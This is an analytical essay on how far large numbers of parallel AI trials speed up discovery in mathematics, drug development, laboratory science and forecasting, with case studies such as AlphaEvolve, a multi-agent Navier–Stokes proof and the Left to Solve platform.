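Building on earlier trials helps mainly because later trials can use structure that the search has discovered. In the packing task, one agent suggested choosing positions where a piece touches as many others as possible. A second agent made this rule fast enough to use, and a third extended it to count contact with the walls. Each improvement raised the chance that the next trial would succeed (p in the formula for independent trials). More trials from the original starting point would have left p unchanged.

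This makes evolutionary search a shortcut in the sense used here, but it works only when partial progress can be measured. Neither evolution nor communication between agents would help with a well-made lock or a good cipher, where there is no sign that a nearly correct guess is close. More agents help find each useful step sooner, but the search also needs a checker that can recognise the step.

Some of the structure also comes from training. Ono Filho found that in its first round on a problem about spacing 16 points, Claude Opus 5 wrote a program that matched the best published value. It had no earlier results to learn from, so the search only confirmed that the program worked.

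For forecasts, the number of agents is therefore a poor measure of how well a group can search. In Park and colleagues' tests, a small group that shared results could match a larger one whose agents worked alone. A large group can share results too, but the largest team in these tests had only five agents, and Park and colleagues warn that returns may diminish beyond that.

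## The record of AI systems in mathematics and algorithm design

In the experiments so far, researchers could change the number of trials while keeping the model and the problems the same. Published discoveries rarely allow that comparison. A company usually makes one large effort with its best model and announces the result if it succeeds. These discoveries are still useful evidence because some settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

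### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In December 2023 Google DeepMind announced a record "cap set" found by FunSearch, an early evolutionary search in which a language model writes programs. A cap set is a collection of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie in a line. The card game Set is the case n = 4, where a player can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without three of them forming a set. For n = 8 there are 6,561 points, and FunSearch found a cap set with 512 of them, where the largest previously known had 496.

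A set of 6,561 points has about 10^1975 subsets, too many to test one by one. The language model wrote short functions that gave each point a priority. A fixed program then added the points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. A short function can describe only a fairly regular set, and the best cap sets happen to be regular.

DeepMind reported in *Nature* that the number of programs was on the order of a million, but only four of 140 runs reached the record of 512. If the team had stopped after ten runs, its chance of finding the record would have been about one in four. A paper that described only a successful run would not have shown readers that 97% of runs failed.

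AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, needed thousands of samples where FunSearch had used millions, according to AlphaEvolve's white paper. It also benefited from better models, while FunSearch used small models and gained nothing from larger ones. The sample counts aren't quite comparable, since AlphaEvolve could rewrite hundreds of lines at a time and spend hours testing a single program, but the use of a better model to propose programs probably explains part of the difference.

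AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, uses 49. The white paper covers 54 matrix sizes, and AlphaEvolve beat the best known method for 14 of them, matched it for 38 and fell short on two. Using the 48-multiplication method recursively to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n^2.79 steps, compared with n^2.81 for the older method.

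Outside mathematics, the system also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. DeepMind could measure this gain by simulation before deploying the rule.

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported both failures and successes. It matched the best known result on most of the problems and beat it on several. It found no counterexamples to some famous conjectures, including Sendov's and Crouzeix's, but this is weak evidence against the system because both may well be true. Its difficulties in number theory are more informative. When asked to design weights for estimating how many primes there are, AlphaEvolve made poor use of the problem's structure, even with expert hints of the kind that had helped on other problems.

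These are mostly problems whose solution is an object that can be scored, such as a set of points, whereas a partly finished proof has no obvious score. For one problem, AlphaEvolve found a promising construction, and a different Google model, Deep Think, then proved that it works in general.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time, despite the fluid's internal friction. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for an answer.

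OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches thin, spinning faster and faster as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called this the most important proof from an AI model up to then, by a significant margin, provided that it survived further scrutiny. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean.

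OpenAI's effort began on 1 September 2026, after its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. They had been training a new internal model for a few days and set it to work on all the open Clay problems and a few others. The Navier–Stokes problem can be solved either by proving that flows stay smooth or by giving an example of one that doesn't, and OpenAI gave these versions to separate groups of agents. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group.

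The agents solved an easier problem first. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction, and proved that a flow can break down with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Clay problems, and showed them the Euler proof. During the effort, the staff switched to a further-trained version of the model and used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them to the others.

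The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking the Lean version took GPT-6 Astra another 17 hours. The agents had sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and written about 130 billion tokens. That is over 9,000 times as many tokens as Claude wrote to find the core of its 3-SAT algorithm. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called the process very expensive but said such costs tend to fall, as The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports.

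### Earlier ideas and the dispute over credit

The outside force is important to the proof, and mathematicians thought of using it before OpenAI did. The Clay problem allows a force, but most experts leave it out because they expect flows to behave the same way with or without one. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that the force might be enough to make the equations break down. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up this approach with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they used Anthropic's models to help. On 15 August, after about a year of slow progress, they proved that the Euler equations break down when a force is allowed.

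OpenAI's agents could therefore read published work on the kind of flow they needed. Their proof also leaves open whether a Navier–Stokes flow can break down without a force, which is the version of the problem most experts had in mind.

Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this and says its staff had heard only a rumour and later realised whom it was about. It says that after finishing, they contacted the two researchers to offer a joint announcement, believing that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, and learned that the pair's result concerned the Euler equations. OpenAI acknowledges that they reached that result first and points out that its own Euler proof concerns the case without a force.

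The dispute is also about the researchers' private work. OpenAI says that none of its researchers or agents saw that work before its release and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. The case led Axios to ask whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.

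It also affects how much can be learned about search from the run. Even a vague rumour that a problem has been solved is a reason to devote more resources to it, and a hint about the method can replace an enormous number of trials. The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI knew, and its account of the run can't resolve that disagreement.

### Were 10,000 agents necessary?

OpenAI does not report trying Navier–Stokes with the same model and hints but fewer agents. Its groups of agents varied in size, but they also worked on different versions of the problem, so comparing them wouldn't do much to show whether the number of agents mattered.

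A single success is weak evidence of how many trials a problem needs. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agents had worked independently. If each had a one in 3,000 chance of finding the proof, at least one of 10,000 agents would succeed 96% of the time. If the chance were one in three, success would be practically certain with 10,000 agents, but even ten would be enough 98% of the time. Someone who saw only the one successful run couldn't tell which case it was.

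The number is even harder to interpret because the real agents shared their results. The proof may have needed thousands of partial results from different agents, or a few dozen agents may have done nearly all the useful work. About a hundred agents were enough for the Euler proof, which addressed a closely related problem, but this problem may have needed more.

The 10,000 agents, running in parallel for 88 hours, produced 130 billion tokens, or about 40 tokens a second each. If all those tokens were necessary, a single agent writing at that speed would have needed about a century.

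OpenAI's next large release suggests that many hard problems need far less computing than Navier–Stokes did. In October it published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about three hours of computing per result, which it converts very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times as many tokens.

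The harder results may still have needed more computing. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for one of them, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about how the primes are distributed), and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed much more computing. The October problems also differed from Navier–Stokes, and the model had probably improved by then. The release therefore shows that an impressive result can be achieved without a huge number of agents, but not that one agent could have solved Navier–Stokes.

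### The weekend of 2,600 problems

Guillaume Baud, an 18-year-old engineering student in France, launched the website Left to Solve on 26 November 2026. Volunteers connect their own AI agents, each agent picks a problem and submits a proof, and Lean checks it. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems* described a single weekend's work at the end of the month, and IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026) gave the site's count as 2,616.

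The site publishes attempts as well as successes, including a "graveyard" of attempts that agents gave up on. Partway through the first day, its front page gave these figures:

| First day, 26 November | Number |
|---|---|
| People whose agents took part | 119 |
| Problems taken | 1,109 |
| Proofs sent | 520 |
| Proofs that Lean accepted | 357 |
| Open problems solved so far | 0 |

Nearly all the early successes were therefore Lean proofs of results that mathematicians already knew. The number of solved problems then rose quickly. Kommersant's *Во Франции запустили сайт Left to Solve* (2026) reported almost 2,000 by 29 November. 新智元's *全球AI数学大会战* (2026) put the total above 2,400 after nearly 9,000 submissions in 48 hours. That would mean about one submission in four succeeded, but some of the article's other figures contradict each other. Submissions also undercount trials, because an agent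 can write and discard many proofs on its owner's computer before sending one.

The total of 2,616 must include known results, open problems whose Lean statements somebody added within a few days of the start, or both. Lean can check a proof only if somebody has first written the problem in Lean, and on the first day only 1,939 of the site's 57,410 open problems had a Lean statement.

Most of the solved problems came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), according to Kommersant. Claude Opus 5.5 proved one of them, a 2011 conjecture about a rule for computing the terms of a sequence, in 37 lines of Lean. A problem like this may stay open for 15 years because few people try it.

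A more serious concern is that some proofs answer the wrong question. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Richard DeMillo, notes that many accepted proofs have already turned out to do this, and that thousands still need someone to judge them. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) similarly warns that, although a Lean check is informative, people need to run further tests when an AI wrote the code.

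Lean checks exactly whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but the statement may contain a mistake, and a search across thousands of problems will tend to find the faulty statements first. Suppose a site has 10,000 formal statements, 2% of them contain a mistake that makes them easy to prove, and agents can prove 1% of the others. The agents will prove about 200 faulty statements and 98 correct ones, so only about a third of the accepted proofs will solve the intended problem. Using more agents wouldn't raise that share unless they also proved more of the correct statements.

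### A community of 936 agents

Many research questions have no formal statement. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks, mostly on training or examining small language models. They wrote 936 studies, posted them to a shared preprint server and reviewed each other's work. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers.

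The agents checked results well when they ran the code. One agent turned 276 criticisms from reviewers into scripts and ran them on the original data. The scripts overturned a study's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. Agents that only read the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

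New ideas were scarcer. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones) with 166 human-written conference papers on the same subject.

| | Agents' studies | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced something new, such as a method, phenomenon or benchmark | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

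This comparison is unfair to the agents because conferences reject many papers, often for lack of novelty, whereas the agents' studies had passed no such filter. In a second comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies against similar preprints by people, with authorship hidden. The human papers scored only 0.39 points out of ten higher on novelty, while the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher on rigour. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results.

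The agents also didn't build on each other's work much, and their chains of citations were no deeper than chance would produce. In controlled trials, agents that could see the others' scores tended to converge on whatever scored best early on. Sharing worked better in Park and colleagues' experiments, where the instructions discouraged this. Putting many agents in contact is apparently not enough, though these agents might have produced more ideas with better instructions or a better model.

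### Missing failures and changing models

In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao said of AI in mathematics that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Ten announced solutions could come from twenty attempts or from ten thousand. Tao also noted that companies often don't disclose the cost, that experts may have guided the model in unpublished ways, and that part of the answer may already have been in the literature. The October release is an example of unpublished guidance, since OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its results.

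A few groups have reported how many problems they tried. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on open problems from two collections and used Lean to check its proofs. The table shows their results alongside those of two other groups.

| Effort | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
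| Tsoukalas and colleagues, OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra on Erdős problems | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions only | about 4,000 | about 234 | about 6% |

The shares can't be used to rank the systems, because the problems differ. Bloom chose his 68 problems for their interest and difficulty, after earlier systems had solved some easier ones. But the shares do reflect the failed attempts that the announcements leave out. If each of OpenAI's failed attempts in October cost as much as a successful one, each full solution cost roughly $1,700 to $17,000 instead of $100 to $1,000.

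Published failures would also need careful interpretation. The Riemann hypothesis was among the problems that OpenAI's agents tried in September before staff moved them to Navier–Stokes. According to 新智元, Alpöge and Claude produced a 17-million-line Lean proof of a more general version in November. The September failure is evidence about what that model could do with those instructions in a few days, but it is very weak evidence about whether AI could solve the problem.

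Even a complete list of attempts wouldn't separate the effect of more trials from that of a better model, because companies tend to change both at once. The Navier–Stokes run began with a model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and switched to a better version partway through. In a more useful comparison by Tsoukalas and colleagues, their most capable agent, which used a more elaborate search, solved the same Erdős problems as a basic agent but cost less on the hardest ones.

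OpenAI could do something similar for Navier–Stokes by running a hundred agents on the September model and 10,000 on GPT-6 Astra, giving both groups the same hints and removing the original proof from anything they can read. Each version would need several runs, since a single run could succeed or fail by luck. A large run would cost millions of dollars, and OpenAI may have little reason to pay for these runs now that it has the proof.

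## Trials that must be run in the physical or social world

OpenAI's agents could prove the Navier–Stokes result within days because computers did all the work, including the checking. Researchers must test a possible drug in cells, then animals, then people, and designing the drug faster doesn't make any of them respond sooner.

Suppose an AI system proposes a million compounds for treating a disease. Each test takes a week, and the laboratory has a thousand test places. Testing every compound takes

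1,000,000 / 1,000 × 1 week = 1,000 weeks,

or about 19 years. If the system wrote its list in an hour instead of a month, the laboratory would save at most a month. Ten times as many test places would cut the 19 years to about two, and a million places would cut it to a week. Beyond that, more places wouldn't help.

The laboratory can also test the most promising compounds first. A long list of proposals is worth little without a good way to choose from it. If 100 of the million compounds work, a laboratory testing in random order needs about ten weeks to find the first. If a model can put half of those 100 among its top 5,000, the laboratory finds 50 in five weeks.

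*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can improve the design of the next experiment even where physical experiments limit the speed of research. If 1,024 explanations fit the existing data, testing them one by one takes about 500 tests on average, but ten tests are enough if each rules out half of the remaining explanations. Tests in biology are rarely that decisive. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

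Some physical tests can be run in very large numbers. In 2023 Kotaro Tsuboyama and colleagues described a method that can measure, in one week, how stably up to 900,000 small proteins fold. Each protein carries a copy of its own genetic code, so many can be tested in the same tube. An enzyme cuts up the loosely folded proteins, and a sequencing machine identifies the ones that survive. In *Scaling Science*, Ding (2026) puts the number of usable measurements from this work at about 776,000. Patients can't be pooled in this way, and a trial of a drug for a chronic disease may have to follow them for years.

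*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that as the cost of generating hypotheses approaches zero, the backlog will move to laboratory testing, because the cost of physical tests probably won't fall without major investment. This prediction is more convincing for tests on patients than for tests on proteins.

### Sixty years of faster screening

Drug companies have already gone through a huge increase in the number of candidate drugs. According to a 2012 review by Scannell and three colleagues, quoted in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. From the mid-1990s, the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold.

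Over the same decades, the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per approved drug rose nearly a hundredfold, doubling about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Most of this money went on drugs that failed, and candidates became more likely to fail in clinical trials than in the 1970s. The 2012 review called the trend "Eroom's law", after Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) with "Moore" spelled backwards.

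This history shows that an enormous increase in candidates can fail to make discovery cheaper. Faster screening may still have been useful. Costs might have risen even more without it, since regulators came to demand more evidence and a new drug has to compete with all the good ones already on sale.

Scannell and Bosley's explanation is that the tests were poor predictors of what would happen in people. In their model, each candidate has a score on a laboratory test and a true quality in patients. Both follow bell curves with correlation r, as in the earlier calculation for noisy scores. The company takes forward only candidates whose score passes a threshold s, and a candidate is good if its quality passes a threshold q. The chance that a selected candidate is good is

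P(quality ≥ q and score ≥ s) / P(score ≥ s).

Testing more candidates lets the company raise s and still have a candidate to take forward. The table applies this formula to one of their cases, in which one candidate in 100,000 is good.

| Candidates tested for each one taken forward | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.18% | 0.45% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.36% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
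| 1,000,000 | 0.65% | 2.0% | 5.4% |

A company that starts in the top left corner of the table can double its success rate by testing ten times as many candidates, but raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps more. Raising it to 0.6 helps more than testing a hundred times as many. If the correlation were zero, every entry would be 0.001%, the same as picking candidates blindly.

Scannell and Bosley find that a rise of 0.1 in the correlation often outweighs a tenfold increase in candidates and sometimes offsets a hundredfold one. They suspect that many people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise. Adding candidates also helps more when the test is better. In the table, a hundredfold increase in candidates multiplies the success rate by 3.6 when r is 0.4 and by 5.4 when r is 0.6.

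They also suggest that the tests might have got worse on average because a good laboratory model of a disease leads to a cure, after which researchers move on to diseases whose models are poor. In the mid-twentieth century, companies tested few compounds but often tried them on patients early, and one patient's response predicts other patients' responses very well.

The claim that r fell for sixty years is a hypothesis. Nobody can measure r precisely, because that would require giving a large sample of untested compounds to people. There is some evidence that today's tests are poor, though it doesn't prove that earlier ones were better. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that 75–90% of preclinical results from high-profile journals fail when other laboratories repeat the experiments, and a finding that only about a third of highly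 cited animal studies carried over to randomised human trials.

The comparison also leaves out the time and money each improvement takes. Raising r by 0.1 might take a decade of biological research, while a company can buy ten times as many tests. Quality may not follow a bell curve, though Scannell and Bosley got similar results from most of the other distributions they tried. They also noticed that drug approvals rose from about 2012, and they attribute this to better tests for some cancers and rare genetic diseases. That would fit their theory, but they had only a few years of data.

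If they are right, AI will help drug discovery much more by predicting patients' responses than by proposing compounds.

### Two thousand agents and 74 mice

In October 2026 OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research announced a project that shows how uneven the time savings can be. The data came from a physical experiment in which PerturbAI disrupted 1,947 disease-linked genes in the brains of 74 mice and profiled over 7.7 million cells (Orelli, 2026, *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data*). This took several months, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026).

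EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that 1,946 agents running GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model, took 32 minutes to compare the effects of the disruptions with the scientific literature. In the largest workload, the agents cited more than 700 sources, compared with 11 for a single agent.

Experts compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system wrote them. Of their 60 judgements, 45 favoured the many-agent version, 10 favoured the single agent and 5 were ties. This is decent evidence that the many-agent reports were better, but the experts were judging how promising the explanations looked, and nobody knows yet how many are true.

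One lead concerns Dctn1, a gene linked to Perry syndrome, a rare brain disease. Disrupting it coincided with higher activity in genes that produce cholesterol, so the researchers suggested that cholesterol transport may play a part in neurodegeneration. In October, this hypothesis and the project's other leads still had to be tested in experiments.

The researchers estimated that one person would need several months to a year to work through the data and papers, though they didn't time anyone. Suppose the mouse experiment takes six months, a person takes another six to read the results, and testing the best lead takes six more. The agents would then shorten the project from 18 months to 12. Ten times as many agents would save at most another half an hour.

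That calculation slightly understates the agents' value, because a better-chosen lead could prevent a failed six-month test. Some ideas from AI systems have passed laboratory tests. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that proposed a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Robin did in hours the kind of reading and analysis that takes a team weeks or months. Showing that the treatment works in patients would still require clinical trials.

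### Robot-run laboratories

Robots can run more tests and waste less time between them. In 2025 a group at MIT described CRESt, a system that explored more than 900 chemical recipes and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests in three months, or about 40 a day. It found a fuel-cell catalyst that gives 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The same year, researchers at North Carolina State University reported collecting at least ten times as much data from a robotic system by measuring continuously as reaction conditions changed, instead of waiting for each reaction to settle.

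Many more trials can be run when the reactions are small. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and that Ginkgo's robots had tested them. The best mixture cut the cost of producing the protein by 40%. They showed this for only one protein, so other proteins may need different mixtures.

All 36,000 tests took place in six rounds, so GPT-5 had only five chances to learn from a round and design a better one. An evolutionary search with a fast checker can build on its results hundreds of times. Adding robots allows more tests per round, but running more rounds per year requires faster reactions or faster measurements.

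Few of these projects report what share of their trials worked. One exception is A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the automated analysis had misidentified products and that none of the materials was new. Automated trials can produce errors very quickly when the results are poorly checked.

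Ding mentions an older comparison in materials synthesis. A model trained on past reactions, including failed ones, recommended conditions that worked 89% of the time, against 78% for conditions chosen by experts. At those rates, a hundred successes take about 112 trials instead of 128. Choosing better what to try saves few trials when people already succeed most of the time, and the large savings are in fields where almost every trial fails.

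Ding proposes connecting laboratories so that they share results, including failures, as soon as they have them. Researchers often leave failures out of their papers, so other laboratories repeat them. Sharing would avoid some trials, which is cheaper than automating them.

### A growing backlog

Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and its scientists think of twelve, so its backlog grows by two a month. If AI raises the number of new hypotheses to a hundred a month, the laboratory still tests ten, and the backlog grows by ninety.

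In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. Many also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks move to later stages as earlier stages get easier.

The survey is only modest evidence for that conclusion. The answers are the scientists' own impressions, and the list of untested ideas tends to grow in a busy laboratory with or without AI. The backlog could also grow while progress speeds up, if scientists are testing more hypotheses than before but thinking of new ones even faster.

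Other evidence points the same way, though. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI helps less in the laboratory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Even so, 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. (All of them had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so they were probably keener than most.)

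### Simulation in place of trials

For some questions, computers are close to predicting experimental results well enough to eliminate the laboratory backlog. The program BindCraft designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell. It uses AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, to create and score its designs. In a 2025 paper, between 10% and 100% of the designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target.

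At a 10% success rate, testing 22 designs gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the same chance would require testing about 2,300. The simulation therefore reduces the number of physical tests from thousands to a few dozen, which a small laboratory can run. Some physical testing is still needed. Ding notes that when BindCraft's developers used the later AlphaFold3 to screen designs, a substantial proportion of those that passed the screen failed. Even a protein that attaches to its target may not make a good drug.

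In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* reports that materials scientists who examined them found "mostly junk". GNoME's calculations estimate whether a perfectly ordered crystal would be stable at very low temperature, but they don't show whether anyone can make it or would want to. Many entries were ordered versions of known materials whose atoms mix at random.

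Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, so the calculations had clearly identified some crystals that can exist. But if these researchers didn't need the list, the 736 are no evidence that it leads to new materials. The simulation predicted stability fairly well, but it was a mistake to treat stability as what chemists cared about.

AlphaFold also depended on earlier physical trials. It learned from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. "Virtual cells" are models that predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change, and one of their developers says in GEN's *Virtual cells go multiscale to predict complex biology*, "We do not yet have the equivalent of the PDB for cells". Experiments such as PerturbAI's may eventually supply that equivalent, so some of today's slow trials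 could make future ones unnecessary.

### Forecasting events

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, cutting the initial error by a factor of a thousand (about 2^10) lets a forecaster see about 20 days further ahead, and the next thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. The gain is smaller for real weather because errors in small features such as clouds grow faster. Unlike computational irreducibility, which limits how quickly someone can work out the future, chaos limits even a forecaster with unlimited computing power, unless the measurements also improve.

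In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that these events contain a lot of irreducible error, meaning uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and that the best people are already close to the limit this places on accuracy.

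The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance given everything anyone could know, a forecaster who always says 70% for such events will average

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Nobody can beat 0.21 on average. Someone who says 60% averages 0.22, and someone who says 50% averages 0.25.

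Running a model many times and averaging its forecasts helps a little. If its answers scatter around their own average with standard deviation d, and that average is off by b, the expected score after N runs is

irreducible error + b² + d²/N.

With an irreducible error of 0.21, b = 0.05 and d = 0.1, one run scores 0.2225, ten runs score 0.2135 and a thousand score about 0.2125. Further runs barely improve the score because they all share the same bias.

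It is harder to say how close people are to the limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests how well models and people predict events that haven't happened yet. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests) and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. A straight line through the models' results projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

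A tie would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't get far ahead. A model that scored 0.04 on the same questions would refute it. The 2025 results can't settle this, because models were still behind but improving steadily, and much stronger models have appeared since.

Nobody knows how accurately an election can be forecast, because nobody can rerun one a thousand times to find its true probability. The limit on accuracy also depends on what the forecaster knows. An event that looks like a coin toss to someone who reads the national news may be fairly predictable to someone who has read every local paper, and an AI system can read them all. Superforecasters have beaten other people, but that doesn't show they have used all the available information.

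Measuring progress near the limit is slow too, because a developer can generate forecasts quickly but has to wait for the events. If the difference between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, showing that one is better by 0.01 on average takes about 400 resolved questions, and showing a lead of 0.001 takes about 40,000.

Even a small lead could be valuable to someone who can use it often. A trader with a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet has a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 independent bets. The same lead would be nearly worthless to a government deciding once whether to go to war.

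Forecasts also can't replace every social trial. For example, governments would like to know which school reforms raise people's earnings at age 30. AI agents could design a thousand reforms in an afternoon, but a country has a limited number of schools to try them in, and measuring the effect on children who start school at five would take 25 years.

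## What forecasts of AI capability assume about parallel trials

Some people expect AI to gain a decisive advantage because it can run so many trials at once. Written out in full, their argument needs five premises:

1. Many valuable problems have no shortcut.
2. On those problems, whoever runs more trials gets the better result.
3. AI can run vastly more trials than people can.
4. Computers can check the candidates cheaply and reliably.
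5. The group that runs the most trials gains a lead that its rivals can't close in the time that matters.

Each premise is true of some problems, but the argument works only where all five hold together.

### Shortcuts and the number of trials

One reason to think that many valuable problems lack shortcuts is that people still run trials in fields where they have looked for shortcuts for generations. Drug companies, for example, would pay a great deal to skip clinical trials. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, gives another reason. It argues that a model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. If AI has to form new concepts like these, somebody must test them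 against the physical world, which takes time however fast the model runs.

The main objection is that a more intelligent system might find shortcuts, as engineers did with computer processors, and so avoid trials that people consider unavoidable. Genewein and colleagues argue that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, in reply to the idea that more computing should mean more intelligence if intelligence is largely search. With about 30 legal moves in each chess position, a thousand times more computing would let an exhaustive search look only about two moves further ahead. Progress has come from better ways of choosing what to examine. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) similarly treats hypothesis generation as prediction over a vast space of combinations.

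This objection seems right for most problems people care about, since few of them lack shortcuts the way a well-made lock does. A secret shortcut could still give one group a decisive advantage, but anyone who expects that should forecast model quality instead of the number of copies.

Even where nobody knows a shortcut, the number of trials decides the outcome only under certain conditions, most clearly when competitors propose equally good candidates and only the first success counts, as in bitcoin mining. But AI companies' models differ in quality, and many contests reward a better result even if it comes later. In the battery example, a rival could offset a thousandfold lead in tests by improving its average design by 16%.

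### Copies and checkers

The claim that AI can run vastly more trials is easy to defend. The computing power used to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, each writing about ten words a second, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, because hardware becomes 1.5 times as good, spending 2.5 times as high and algorithms three times as efficient. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion.

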